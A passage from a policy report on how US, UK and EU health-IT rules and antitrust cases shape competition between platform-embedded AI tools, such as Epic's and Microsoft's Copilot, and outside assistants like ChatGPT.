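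Government can also require results from an AI tool's use instead of descriptions of the tool. Nonalgorithmic contrasts HTI-5 with a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatment in advance. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and human review raised that to 84%, so reviewers approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not. These numbers come from using the tool, so no model card would have contained them. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had to sue to obtain records from the pilot, so collecting results doesn't guarantee that anyone outside government will see them.

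### The deferred rules on access by AI

The parts of HTI-5 that ONC put off may matter more for competition. The proposal would have defined "access" to include automated processes run by AI, according to BHM's *HHS Proposes HTI-5 Rule to Deregulate Health IT*. Suppose a hospital buys an AI agent that checks charts overnight for missed test results, with no clinician signed in. Under the proposed wording, a record vendor could not have argued that the law protects only requests by people.

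The existing definition doesn't mention people either, so an AI company could make the same case today. The new wording would have spared that company a legal argument, which is valuable to a start-up facing a company as large as Epic. ChatGPT's connection depends less on the new wording, because each clinician signs in with a personal Epic account.

The proposal would also have made it harder to refuse requests to change a record. Under the infeasibility exception, a vendor can currently turn down an outside company that wants to modify data. McDermott Will & Schulte's *ASTP's HTI-5 Relaxes Certification Criteria While Tightening Information Blocking Exceptions* lists the removal of this ground among the proposed changes, along with tighter limits on when a vendor can offer data in a manner it chooses. The current exception doesn't apply when a hospital asks its own record vendor for access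 to modify data, so a scribe company refused by Epic may do better if its customer makes the request.

The EHR Association (2026), which represents record vendors, had objected to the proposed changes and thanked ONC for the delay. Vendors have reason to be cautious, because an agent can send thousands of requests in a minute, and one that changes charts can repeat a mistake just as fast. But vendors can already refuse access for reasons of security or system performance, so it isn't obvious that they also need a general right to refuse changes to charts.

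HTI-5 thus freed record vendors from disclosure requirements and left them as much discretion over access as before. ONC argues that simpler certification will also bring these vendors new competitors. That may happen in small clinics, but hospitals take years to replace a record system for reasons that have little to do with the cost of certification.

ONC still wants wider access. In the final rule, it writes that it wants future requirements to "move beyond read-only interactions" and cover more kinds of data. It also mentions the Model Context Protocol, a newer standard for connecting language models to data and software. Vendors are not yet required to act on any of this.

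### ChatGPT's connection as a test case

OpenAI's connection of ChatGPT for Healthcare to Epic in September 2026 shows how far the existing rules reach. Epic commented that OpenAI had built the connection with freely available FHIR interfaces, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *New EHR Connection Allows Clinicians to Query Patient Charts Through ChatGPT* (2026). If so, OpenAI didn't need the kind of partnership that Abridge and Microsoft had used to sell their scribes. Epic had an interest in saying this, because it makes the company look open and avoids suggesting that it had endorsed a competitor's product.

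Epic might have offered some access to records even without the rules. Apple used FHIR to bring records from Epic hospitals to iPhones in 2018, years before certification required the interface. But under the law, Epic can't easily withdraw the interface once a product built on it starts to compete with Epic's own.

The table shows which parts of the connection the law secures. It reflects the certification and information-blocking rules before HTI-5 takes effect.

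| What an outside AI tool needs | What the rules secure | What remains with Epic or the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the chart | A standard interface for a defined set of data | Access to data outside that set, within the limits of the information-blocking rules |
| Opening from the chart | A standard way to launch an app for the current patient | Where the app appears and how many clicks it takes |
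| Writing notes or orders | No standard interface | Which changes Epic supports and the hospital allows |
| Affordable access | Limits on fees for the standard interface | Prices for additional services |

Many useful tasks only require reading the chart. A clinician can ask what has changed since the last visit or whether a test result needs attention, and ChatGPT can point to the evidence in the chart. OpenAI had physicians rate responses in 27 uses of the connection, and they judged 99.1% safe on average, across 4,363 ratings. The lowest score was 97.9%, for reviewing medication history and safety (284 tasks).

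The task that looks simplest as a FHIR request produced the most unsafe answers, about six in 284. At that rate, a hospital whose staff asked 2,000 such questions a week would get around 42 unsafe answers. OpenAI ran the evaluation itself, and a safe answer can still leave something out. The rules make the list of prescriptions available, but they don't affect whether a model interprets it correctly.

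Epic has the most control over what outside products can write to its system. It lets them make some changes, such as filing a note, but chooses which ones. A doctor who asks ChatGPT to prepare an order must still enter that order in Epic. If this takes 30 seconds and the doctor places 40 orders a day, it adds 20 minutes of work a day, so an assistant that Epic allows to fill in the order form has a clear advantage. In the earlier economic model, the standard interface lowers c much more for tools that read than for tools that write.

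Placement has a similar effect. When a clinician opens ChatGPT from inside the record software, the certification standard has the software pass along which patient's chart is open. But no rule gives an outside product a place beside the box where a doctor writes to a patient. Epic can put its own drafts there. Doctors might use a competitor's draft less, even if it is better, because it is one screen away.

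Fees seem the smallest of the three obstacles for OpenAI. Under ONC's rules, a record vendor can charge hospitals the cost of supplying the standard interface, but can charge app makers only for additional services. This is partly why the interfaces are "freely available". A scribe that needs deeper access may face other charges. In that case, the ban on charging competitors higher fees protects the scribe in principle, provided that someone can find out what others pay. Disputes over access have also reached the courts, as the next section describes.

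Patients have a stronger claim to their health data than OpenAI does, and the health department strengthened that claim in November 2026. Its new privacy rule gives providers 15 days to answer a request for records, down from 30, and makes transfers to a patient's own health app free, according to *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* (Pennic, 2026). This helps people who want to use ChatGPT with their records at home. But the federal privacy rules for hospitals generally stop applying once the data reaches such an app, so as access gets easier, more of the protection depends on the app's own terms.

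### Epic's Connectors

Epic launched Connectors seven weeks after OpenAI announced its connection to Epic, and the two work in opposite directions. OpenAI's product has the clinician work in ChatGPT, which reads from Epic, while a Connector has the user work with Epic's agent, which calls on the outside app. Landi reports that Connectors also work with the agents that hospitals build in Epic's Agent Factory.

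If a patient asked Emmie for a lift to an appointment, Emmie might use a Connector to book one with a transport company, and the patient would never open that company's app. The company would gain customers without building an assistant or persuading patients to install anything. But Epic's agent would handle the conversation, and the company could find it hard to offer the patient anything else. If two transport companies had Connectors, whoever set Emmie's instructions could decide which one got the booking.

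The permissions are also uneven. Epic's agents can act in outside apps, while ChatGPT could only read from Epic at launch. Safety is a good reason for part of the difference, since a wrong booking does less harm than a wrong prescription. But the difference also gives people more reason to stay in Epic, because they can increasingly use other software from there.

The information-blocking rules barely apply to this arrangement. They concern access to health information, whereas a company that wants Epic's agent to recommend its service is seeking customers. Even if the ban on information blocking were perfectly enforced, Epic could still decide in many cases which services its agent recommends.

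### The European Health Data Space

The European Union regulates record software more directly. Its regulation on the European Health Data Space, which entered into force in March 2025, requires every record system on the EU market to include a standard component for exchanging data and another for logging who has looked at it. A missing component is easier to detect than an unreasonable delay, which investigators must judge case by case under the US law's general ban on interference.

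The European rules focus on patients and the professionals who treat them, including across borders. They don't give AI companies a general right to write to a hospital's records, so a company like OpenAI would still need the hospital, and probably its record vendor, to cooperate.

These rules go further than the US rules in helping outsiders test AI. Researchers and companies will be able to apply to a public body for permission to use health data for approved purposes, including training, testing and evaluating algorithms. They will work in a secure environment and won't be able to take individual patients' data away. A university could compare several sepsis models on records from many hospitals, which in the US usually requires each hospital's consent. Testing an embedded feature would still require access to the product.

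Most of these rules do not apply yet. Exchange of prescriptions and patient summaries starts in March 2029, when most of the provisions on research also take effect. Exchange of test results, medical images and discharge reports follows in March 2031. European governments therefore have time to record how long access takes and how hospitals test their AI tools before the rules apply, which US regulators did not do.

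## What antitrust and competition cases have established

A lawsuit begins with one side's allegations, and many lawsuits end before a court decides whether they are true. If the defendant asks for an early dismissal, the judge assumes the alleged facts are true and decides only whether they would amount to a violation of the law, so a company that loses at that stage can still win the case.

Three lawsuits accuse Epic of using its medical records software to hold back other companies. No court has yet decided in these cases whether Epic's AI features exclude rivals. The cases still matter for AI because an AI scribe company that sued Epic would have to prove many of the same things.

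### Particle Health v. Epic

Particle Health gathers patient records from many providers and supplies them to other companies through APIs. It later began serving health insurers, which want records for tasks such as processing claims. Epic also sells a product to insurers. Particle sued Epic in a New York federal court in September 2024, alleging that Epic used its power in record software to dominate a second market, "payer platforms", which give insurers access to patient data. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Particle Health's antitrust lawsuit against Epic moves forward*, Particle claims that Epic made it "commercially impossible" for any payer platform but its own to reach records stored in Epic's software.

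In September 2025 Judge Naomi Reice Buchwald allowed four of Particle's nine claims against Epic to proceed. Three come under Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the US law against monopolisation. Bloomberg Law's *Epic Systems Will Face Part of Health-Records Antitrust Suit* (2025) lists them as monopolisation, attempted monopolisation and monopoly leveraging (using power in one market to gain power in another). The fourth is that Epic interfered with Particle's contracts. Buchwald dismissed the other five, including those for conspiracy and defamation.

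The ruling in Particle's lawsuit against Epic Systems established only that Particle's allegations, if true, could amount to an antitrust violation. Judge Buchwald wrote that it "remains to be seen" whether evidence will support them, according to The Exponent's *Epic Systems faces antitrust lawsuit* (2025).

Particle Health's antitrust case against Epic now depends on whether payer platforms are a separate market. The two companies disagree even about whether their products do the same basic things, which Judge Buchwald called "frustrating". She limited the first exchange of evidence to who counts as an insurer, what each product does, and what alternatives insurers have. Within weeks the companies were arguing about those limits. *Epic, Particle Health spar over scope of discovery in antitrust lawsuit*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that Particle complained Epic wanted an early judgment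 on the market while withholding the evidence Particle needed to respond.

In another health care case, the medical tape seller Endure Industries accused the purchasing company Vizient of locking in hospital customers. A federal appeals court ruled for Vizient in January 2026 because Endure had not defined a legally sufficient market, according to Gibson Dunn's *Texas Antitrust 2026 First Quarter Update* (2026). The Supreme Court declined to review the case, according to Law360's *High Court Won't Review Medical Tape Antitrust Case*.

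A scribe company suing Epic would face the same problem. Suppose Epic's scribe had 70% of AI note-taking in hospitals that run Epic, 35% in all hospitals, and 15% of all note-taking once dictation and human scribes were included. US courts seldom treat a company with less than half of a market as a monopolist, so the case would probably depend on whether the court accepted "AI scribes for Epic hospitals" as a market. Even Epic's market power in health records depends on whether a court measures its share by hospitals or by beds.

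### Epic's privacy defence

Epic says, in response to Particle, that it was protecting patients. Both companies use Carequality, a national network through which more than 600,000 care providers exchange records. In March 2024 Epic filed a formal dispute with Carequality, claiming that Particle had passed records to companies that used them for purposes other than treatment. In April Epic cut off requests from some of Particle's customers.

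Carequality investigated and found support for part of this. It concluded that two of Particle's customers had taken records by falsely claiming a treatment purpose, and suspended both for 12 months. Particle agreed to a corrective plan and six months of extra oversight. Buchwald called the plan "entirely reasonable", and Epic quotes those words when it describes the ruling as a victory.

The misuse makes Epic's concern credible but doesn't establish Epic's motive. The best evidence of motive would be how Epic treated similar misuse by companies that didn't compete with it, and whether it cut off more of Particle's customers than was needed to address the concern.

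A later case shows that accusations of misuse can be hard to resolve. Epic sued SelfRx, which manages chronic conditions, accusing it of retrieving more than 100,000 records for financial gain. Epic then dropped its claims against SelfRx, and the company said it didn't know who had taken the records (Olsen, 2026, *Epic dismisses claims against SelfRx in medical record misuse lawsuit*). The dismissal doesn't prove either side right, but it suggests that a record vendor can't always identify who is behind a request. Identifying them will become harder if AI agents start requesting charts on other companies' behalf.

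### CureIS and Texas

CureIS Healthcare sells software to managed-care organisations, which run health plans. In May 2025 it sued Epic in a California federal court, alleging that Epic had interfered with CureIS's customers and restricted CureIS's access to their data. It also alleges that Epic has an "Epic-first" policy of pressing customers to choose Epic's own product whenever it has or plans one. Epic disputes the claims.

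Most executives in the Redesign Health survey described their own organisations with the same phrase. A hospital may prefer Epic's products because they are easier to connect, which is lawful, or because Epic has made the alternatives costly, which might be unlawful. To establish the reason, a court would need emails, contracts and testimony about what Epic told its customers.

Texas sued Epic under state law in December 2025. It accuses the company of using its control of patient records to keep out competitors, and of deceptive practices that restrict parents' access to their children's records. Epic has called the suit misguided and said that doctors and health systems, not Epic, decide what parents can see. Unlike Particle or CureIS, a state can demand documents before it sues and doesn't need Epic's cooperation to stay in business, but Texas's complaint still consists of allegations.

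### Why US law seldom makes a company help its rivals

A US company can usually choose whom it deals with, even if it is a monopolist. *AliveCor v. Apple* concerned an app that used heart-rate data from the Apple Watch to look for signs of an irregular rhythm. Apple replaced the algorithm that produced the data, and AliveCor, the app's maker, alleged that Apple did so to favour its own heart-monitoring features. In January 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld judgment for Apple. The court treated the claim as a demand that Apple share data with a competitor, which antitrust law seldom requires.

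In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court gave the main reasons against forcing companies to deal with their competitors. Companies may invest less if they have to share the results. Judges would also have to set prices and terms of access and supervise them for years, which courts do badly.

The main exception comes from *Aspen Skiing* (1985). A company that owned three of the four ski mountains at Aspen ended a joint ticket with the rival that owned the fourth, then refused to sell the rival lift tickets even at full price. The court upheld a verdict against the company, which had given up profitable sales with no good business reason. In *Trinko*, the court later described that case as near the limit of what the law forbids.

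Particle's antitrust case against Epic survived a motion to dismiss partly because Epic cut off access that already existed. MLex's *Epic Systems fails to get Particle's US antitrust claims dismissed* (2025) reports that Judge Buchwald saw grounds for a "non-speculative inference" that Epic's actions were uneconomic. Suppose, for example, that a record vendor earns $2 million a year in fees from an outside scribe and spends $500,000 supporting the connection. If the vendor ends the connection, it loses $1.5 million a year, and a court can ask what it hoped to gain in return. A vendor that never offered a connection has no lost profit to explain.

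A vendor that lets outside AI tools write orders and later stops them takes a greater legal risk than one that never lets them, so the exception could give platforms a reason never to allow outside tools access. Epic could also argue, following *Trinko*, that antitrust law has little to add where federal law already bans information blocking. That argument would be more persuasive if the government had punished more companies for information blocking.

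### The UK investigation of Microsoft

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can set rules for Microsoft without first proving that the company unlawfully refused to deal. A 2024 law lets the CMA give "strategic market status" to a company with substantial and entrenched market power and a position of strategic significance in a digital activity, and then impose conduct requirements on it. According to the CMA's *Strategic Market Status Investigation into Microsoft’s business software ecosystem* (2026), it can impose these requirements without evidence of past or present harm, and they can aim to prevent future harm. The CMA must still consult the public and consider whether each requirement would be effective and proportionate.

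The CMA opened its investigation on 14 May 2026. It covers Microsoft's office software (including the Copilot features in Word, Excel and Outlook), PC and server operating systems, database software and security software. The CMA estimates that more than 20 million people in the UK rely on these products at work.

Three of the concerns apply directly to embedded AI. The first is bundling, because customers may not consider a rival's assistant if their package already includes one. The second is interoperability, because Microsoft could give its own products better access to a customer's data than it gives other products. The third is defaults, such as a feature that is already switched on or a prominently placed button. The CMA notes that AI features can learn from use and become more valuable over time, so an early default could have a lasting effect.

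The fullest complaint about Copilot comes from a competitor that responded to the CMA anonymously (Anonymous provider of AI services, 2026). Microsoft (2026) submitted its defence a day later. The table sets out their positions, none of which the CMA has endorsed.

| Issue | The AI provider's allegation | Microsoft's defence |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Copilot gets better access to emails, files and meetings, and some outside tools need a Copilot licence to get similar access | Outside AI products can use the same interfaces as Microsoft's own |
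| Price | Copilot Chat comes free with most business licences and leads customers to the paid version | Copilot is an optional paid extra that the customer's administrator controls |
| Placement | Copilot has places inside Teams and Office that competitors can't get | Customers can add thousands of outside products, including Google's and Anthropic's |
| Effect of AI | Control over work data becomes more valuable | New competitors can build software more easily, and rival assistants have hundreds of millions of users |

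On price, both descriptions can be accurate, because Copilot Chat and the paid Copilot are different products.

The disagreement about data is the most important. The anonymous provider concedes that outsiders can reach some of the data through Microsoft's general interface, but argues that this access is worse for meetings, protected files and documents open on screen. The CMA could test this by giving Copilot and an outside assistant, both running the same model, the same 100 questions about the same meetings, emails and files. Any large difference in their answers would then come from the access and software around the model.

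Microsoft's evidence of competition is weaker than it looks. It points to ChatGPT's popularity, but most people can use ChatGPT without giving up Word or Outlook. It also cites Okta customers who combine products from many companies, but they already buy their login software from an outside supplier, so they may be unusually willing to mix products. The anonymous provider cites an estimate by the research firm Gartner that Microsoft 365 has 77% of the market for online office software. That figure is more relevant to market power, but it doesn't show why customers stay. The CMA commissioned interviews to find out how customers choose software and whether they could switch (*Microsoft's business software ecosystem*, 2026).

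On 16 October the CMA proposed to designate Microsoft. It provisionally concluded that the company had a "strong position" in all five activities, and that this strength came from customers' barriers to switching (Ingham, 2026, *Microsoft faces tougher UK oversight under CMA proposal*). Microsoft disagreed and called its products, including Copilot, "open and interoperable". The proposal leaves open whether other AI providers can compete with Copilot on equal terms, which the CMA still plans to investigate (Woollacott, 2026, *Microsoft’s business software practices under scrutiny by UK markets regulator*).

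The CMA published the responses on 2 December. EconoTimes' *CMA Publishes Microsoft Software Review Responses Ahead of 2027 Decision* (2026) reports that Google, which sells competing office software, supported designation, while Microsoft argued that the scope was too broad and that commercial success isn't evidence of entrenched power. The Open Cloud Coalition cited an estimate that Microsoft's licensing terms cost the UK public sector about £60 million a year, or roughly 3% of the £1.9 billion it spent on Microsoft licences in 2024–25. That estimate concerns the cost of running Microsoft's software on other clouds and doesn't cover Copilot.

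The final decision is due by 13 February 2027, according to the CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026). Designation alone would not change anything about Copilot, because the CMA would still have to develop specific rules and consult on them.

### European action on WhatsApp and Android

European competition law is also more likely than US law to require access. In February 2025 the EU's highest court ruled on Google's refusal to let an app for charging electric cars work with Android Auto, its software for car screens. The court held that a dominant company that built a platform for outsiders to use can break the law by refusing access, even if the company seeking access could survive without it. The dominant company can still refuse for reasons such as security. An AI developer could try to use this ruling against a platform that already accepts outside apps.

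Meta's dispute over WhatsApp raises a similar issue. In October 2025 Meta announced terms that would bar companies from offering general-purpose chatbots through WhatsApp's business interface, while its own Meta AI stayed in the app. Meta argued that the chatbots strained systems it had built for other purposes. In December Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the terms during an investigation, and the European Commission opened its own case. In February 2026 the Commission told Meta it intended to impose temporary measures. In March Meta said it would let rival chatbots into WhatsApp in Europe for 12 months, for a fee. Temporary measures like these rest on preliminary views, but they can protect competitors before a full investigation ends. Meta's fee also shows that a right of access does little for competitors without a rule on price.

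For Android, the European Commission is using the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which places obligations on designated "gatekeepers" without requiring proof that they harmed competition. In January 2026 it opened proceedings to specify how Google must give other companies' AI services access to the Android features that Gemini uses, which it could do without accusing Google of an infringement. Microsoft is a gatekeeper for Windows, but the same obligations don't automatically apply to Copilot in its office software.

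### Google's search remedies and Gemini

The US search case against Google has gone the furthest of these cases. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta found after a trial that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search, partly through contracts that made its search engine the default on phones and browsers. He did not find that Google had a monopoly in AI.

His remedies of September 2025 nevertheless cover the Gemini app, to stop Google from using the same methods to win the next market. Google may not sign exclusive contracts to distribute Gemini or require phone makers to install it in order to get Google's app store. But Google can still pay for Gemini to be installed or featured, and Mehta refused to make it sell the Chrome browser. Google must also share some search data with qualified competitors, which can include AI companies. Both sides appealed in early 2026.

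The remedies leave Google with considerable advantages. A phone maker can install ChatGPT beside Gemini, but the user may still see Gemini first if Google pays more for the best position.

### Copilot's price and the ChatGPT users' suit

In October 2025 the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission sued Microsoft, alleging that it had misled roughly 2.7 million subscribers after adding Copilot to its Microsoft 365 plans for individuals and families and raising their prices. The yearly price of a personal plan rose from A$109 to A$159. The regulator alleges that Microsoft told subscribers to accept the change or cancel, and revealed a cheaper plan without Copilot only to people who had begun to cancel. In November 2025 Microsoft apologised to subscribers for not being clearer and offered refunds to those who switched to the cheaper plan.

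The UK has opened a similar investigation. From January 2025, Microsoft gave subscribers Copilot at no extra charge for the rest of their term, then moved them by default to a higher-priced plan, according to Slaughter and May's *CMA investigates Microsoft over marketing of subscription plans*. On 27 July, the CMA began investigating whether Microsoft gave customers clear information about their options, according to its *Microsoft consumer protection enforcement case* (2026). The CMA has not reached a conclusion.

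Both cases concern whether Microsoft misled its customers. Their outcomes would not show whether it excluded or harmed other AI companies, and Microsoft could still face a complaint about bundling even if it wins both. The alleged conduct shows how a platform can charge people for AI they never asked for, so subscriptions that include Copilot are poor evidence of demand for it.

In the United States, a group of ChatGPT users sued Microsoft over its cloud agreement with OpenAI, alleging that Microsoft undermined OpenAI by making it use only Microsoft's computers. In September 2026 a California federal judge dismissed their antitrust claim but refused to send the remaining claims to private arbitration, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. The dismissal has little bearing on Copilot or Epic, because the dispute concerned a developer's supply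 of computing power, not its access to customers.

### Unbundling and choice screens

The European Commission's case over Teams, Microsoft's meeting software, is the closest model for unbundling Copilot. In September 2025 the Commission accepted binding commitments from Microsoft to sell its office suites without Teams at a lower price, make competing products work better with them, and let customers move their data. The anonymous provider cites the Commission's view that most customers "centralise on one product over time", even if they keep using another for some tasks. But the Commission accepted the commitments without establishing that Microsoft had broken the law, so the decision supports a case about Copilot less strongly than a final ruling would.

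Whether unbundling works depends on how much less the suite costs without the AI assistant. Suppose an office suite with an AI assistant costs $40 a month per person, and a rival assistant costs $15. If the suite without AI costs $38, a customer that wants the rival pays $53, so the rival has to be worth $13 more than the platform's assistant. If the suite without AI costs $28, the customer pays $43, and the rival has to be worth only $3 more.

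Unbundling should generally help safety oversight. An organisation deciding whether to buy an AI feature has a chance to ask who tested it, and a hospital that hasn't already paid for a feature has less reason to switch it on. But a small hospital might choose a cheap outside tool with less monitoring than the platform's own. Unbundling also doesn't give outside researchers any new access.

A choice screen asks users to pick a product instead of giving them a default. Microsoft agreed to show one for web browsers in Europe but failed to show it to millions of people for a long period. The European Commission fined it €561 million in 2013. Such a remedy needs continued monitoring, which is fairly easy because authorities can see whether the screen appears.

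Choice screens suit phones better than hospitals. If each nurse chose an assistant, a hospital could have six models reading charts, and staff would have to watch for six sets of errors. It would be more sensible for the hospital to approve the options first or make the choice itself. People also tend to pick names they know, so a choice screen might mainly help ChatGPT and do little for a small company with a safer medical tool.

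### Equal access and separation

Equal access would address the platform's advantage most directly, by reducing the part of the connection cost that the platform controls. The anonymous provider proposes that Microsoft's own AI products use only public interfaces. If Copilot depended on the same interface as its competitors, Microsoft would have a strong reason to make that interface good. The rule would also be easier to enforce than a general duty to be fair, because an inspector could check which interfaces Copilot uses. Microsoft already says that others can use the same interfaces. If that is true, the rule should burden it little.

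The same rule could make embedded AI easier to test. If Epic's drafting feature had to get its data through an interface that outside tools can also use, a hospital could test Epic's feature and a competitor's on the same invented charts and know that both received the same information. It could then separate the effect of the data from the effect of the model, which few field tests have done.

The danger of giving outside agents equal access is that more companies would hold sensitive data and be able to act on it. When researchers found a flaw that could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak files, Microsoft fixed it for every customer at once. If 20 outside agents had the same access and the same flaw, 20 companies would have to fix it. Equal terms should therefore include equal safety conditions. A platform could require every agent to keep logs, pass a security test and let the customer switch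 it off, as long as its own agent met the same conditions. Someone other than the platform should be able to review a refusal, because the platform could use safety as an excuse to delay access.

Separation goes further and, in its strongest form, would require a company to sell either the platform or the AI business. This would remove the platform's motive to favour its own AI, but could make errors involving both the record system and the AI harder to trace. Judge Mehta refused to break up Google even after finding an illegal monopoly, so a US court seems unlikely to order separation where nobody has yet proved one.

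A milder form of separation would keep the company whole but divide some of its staff. For example, Epic could have one team that reviews outside AI tools and another that sells Epic's own tools and can't see the reviewers' files. The reviewers would apply the same published tests to Epic's tools and outside ones, and report how long each review took so that an investigator could compare the waiting times. Hospitals would still have a single supplier to call when something went wrong.
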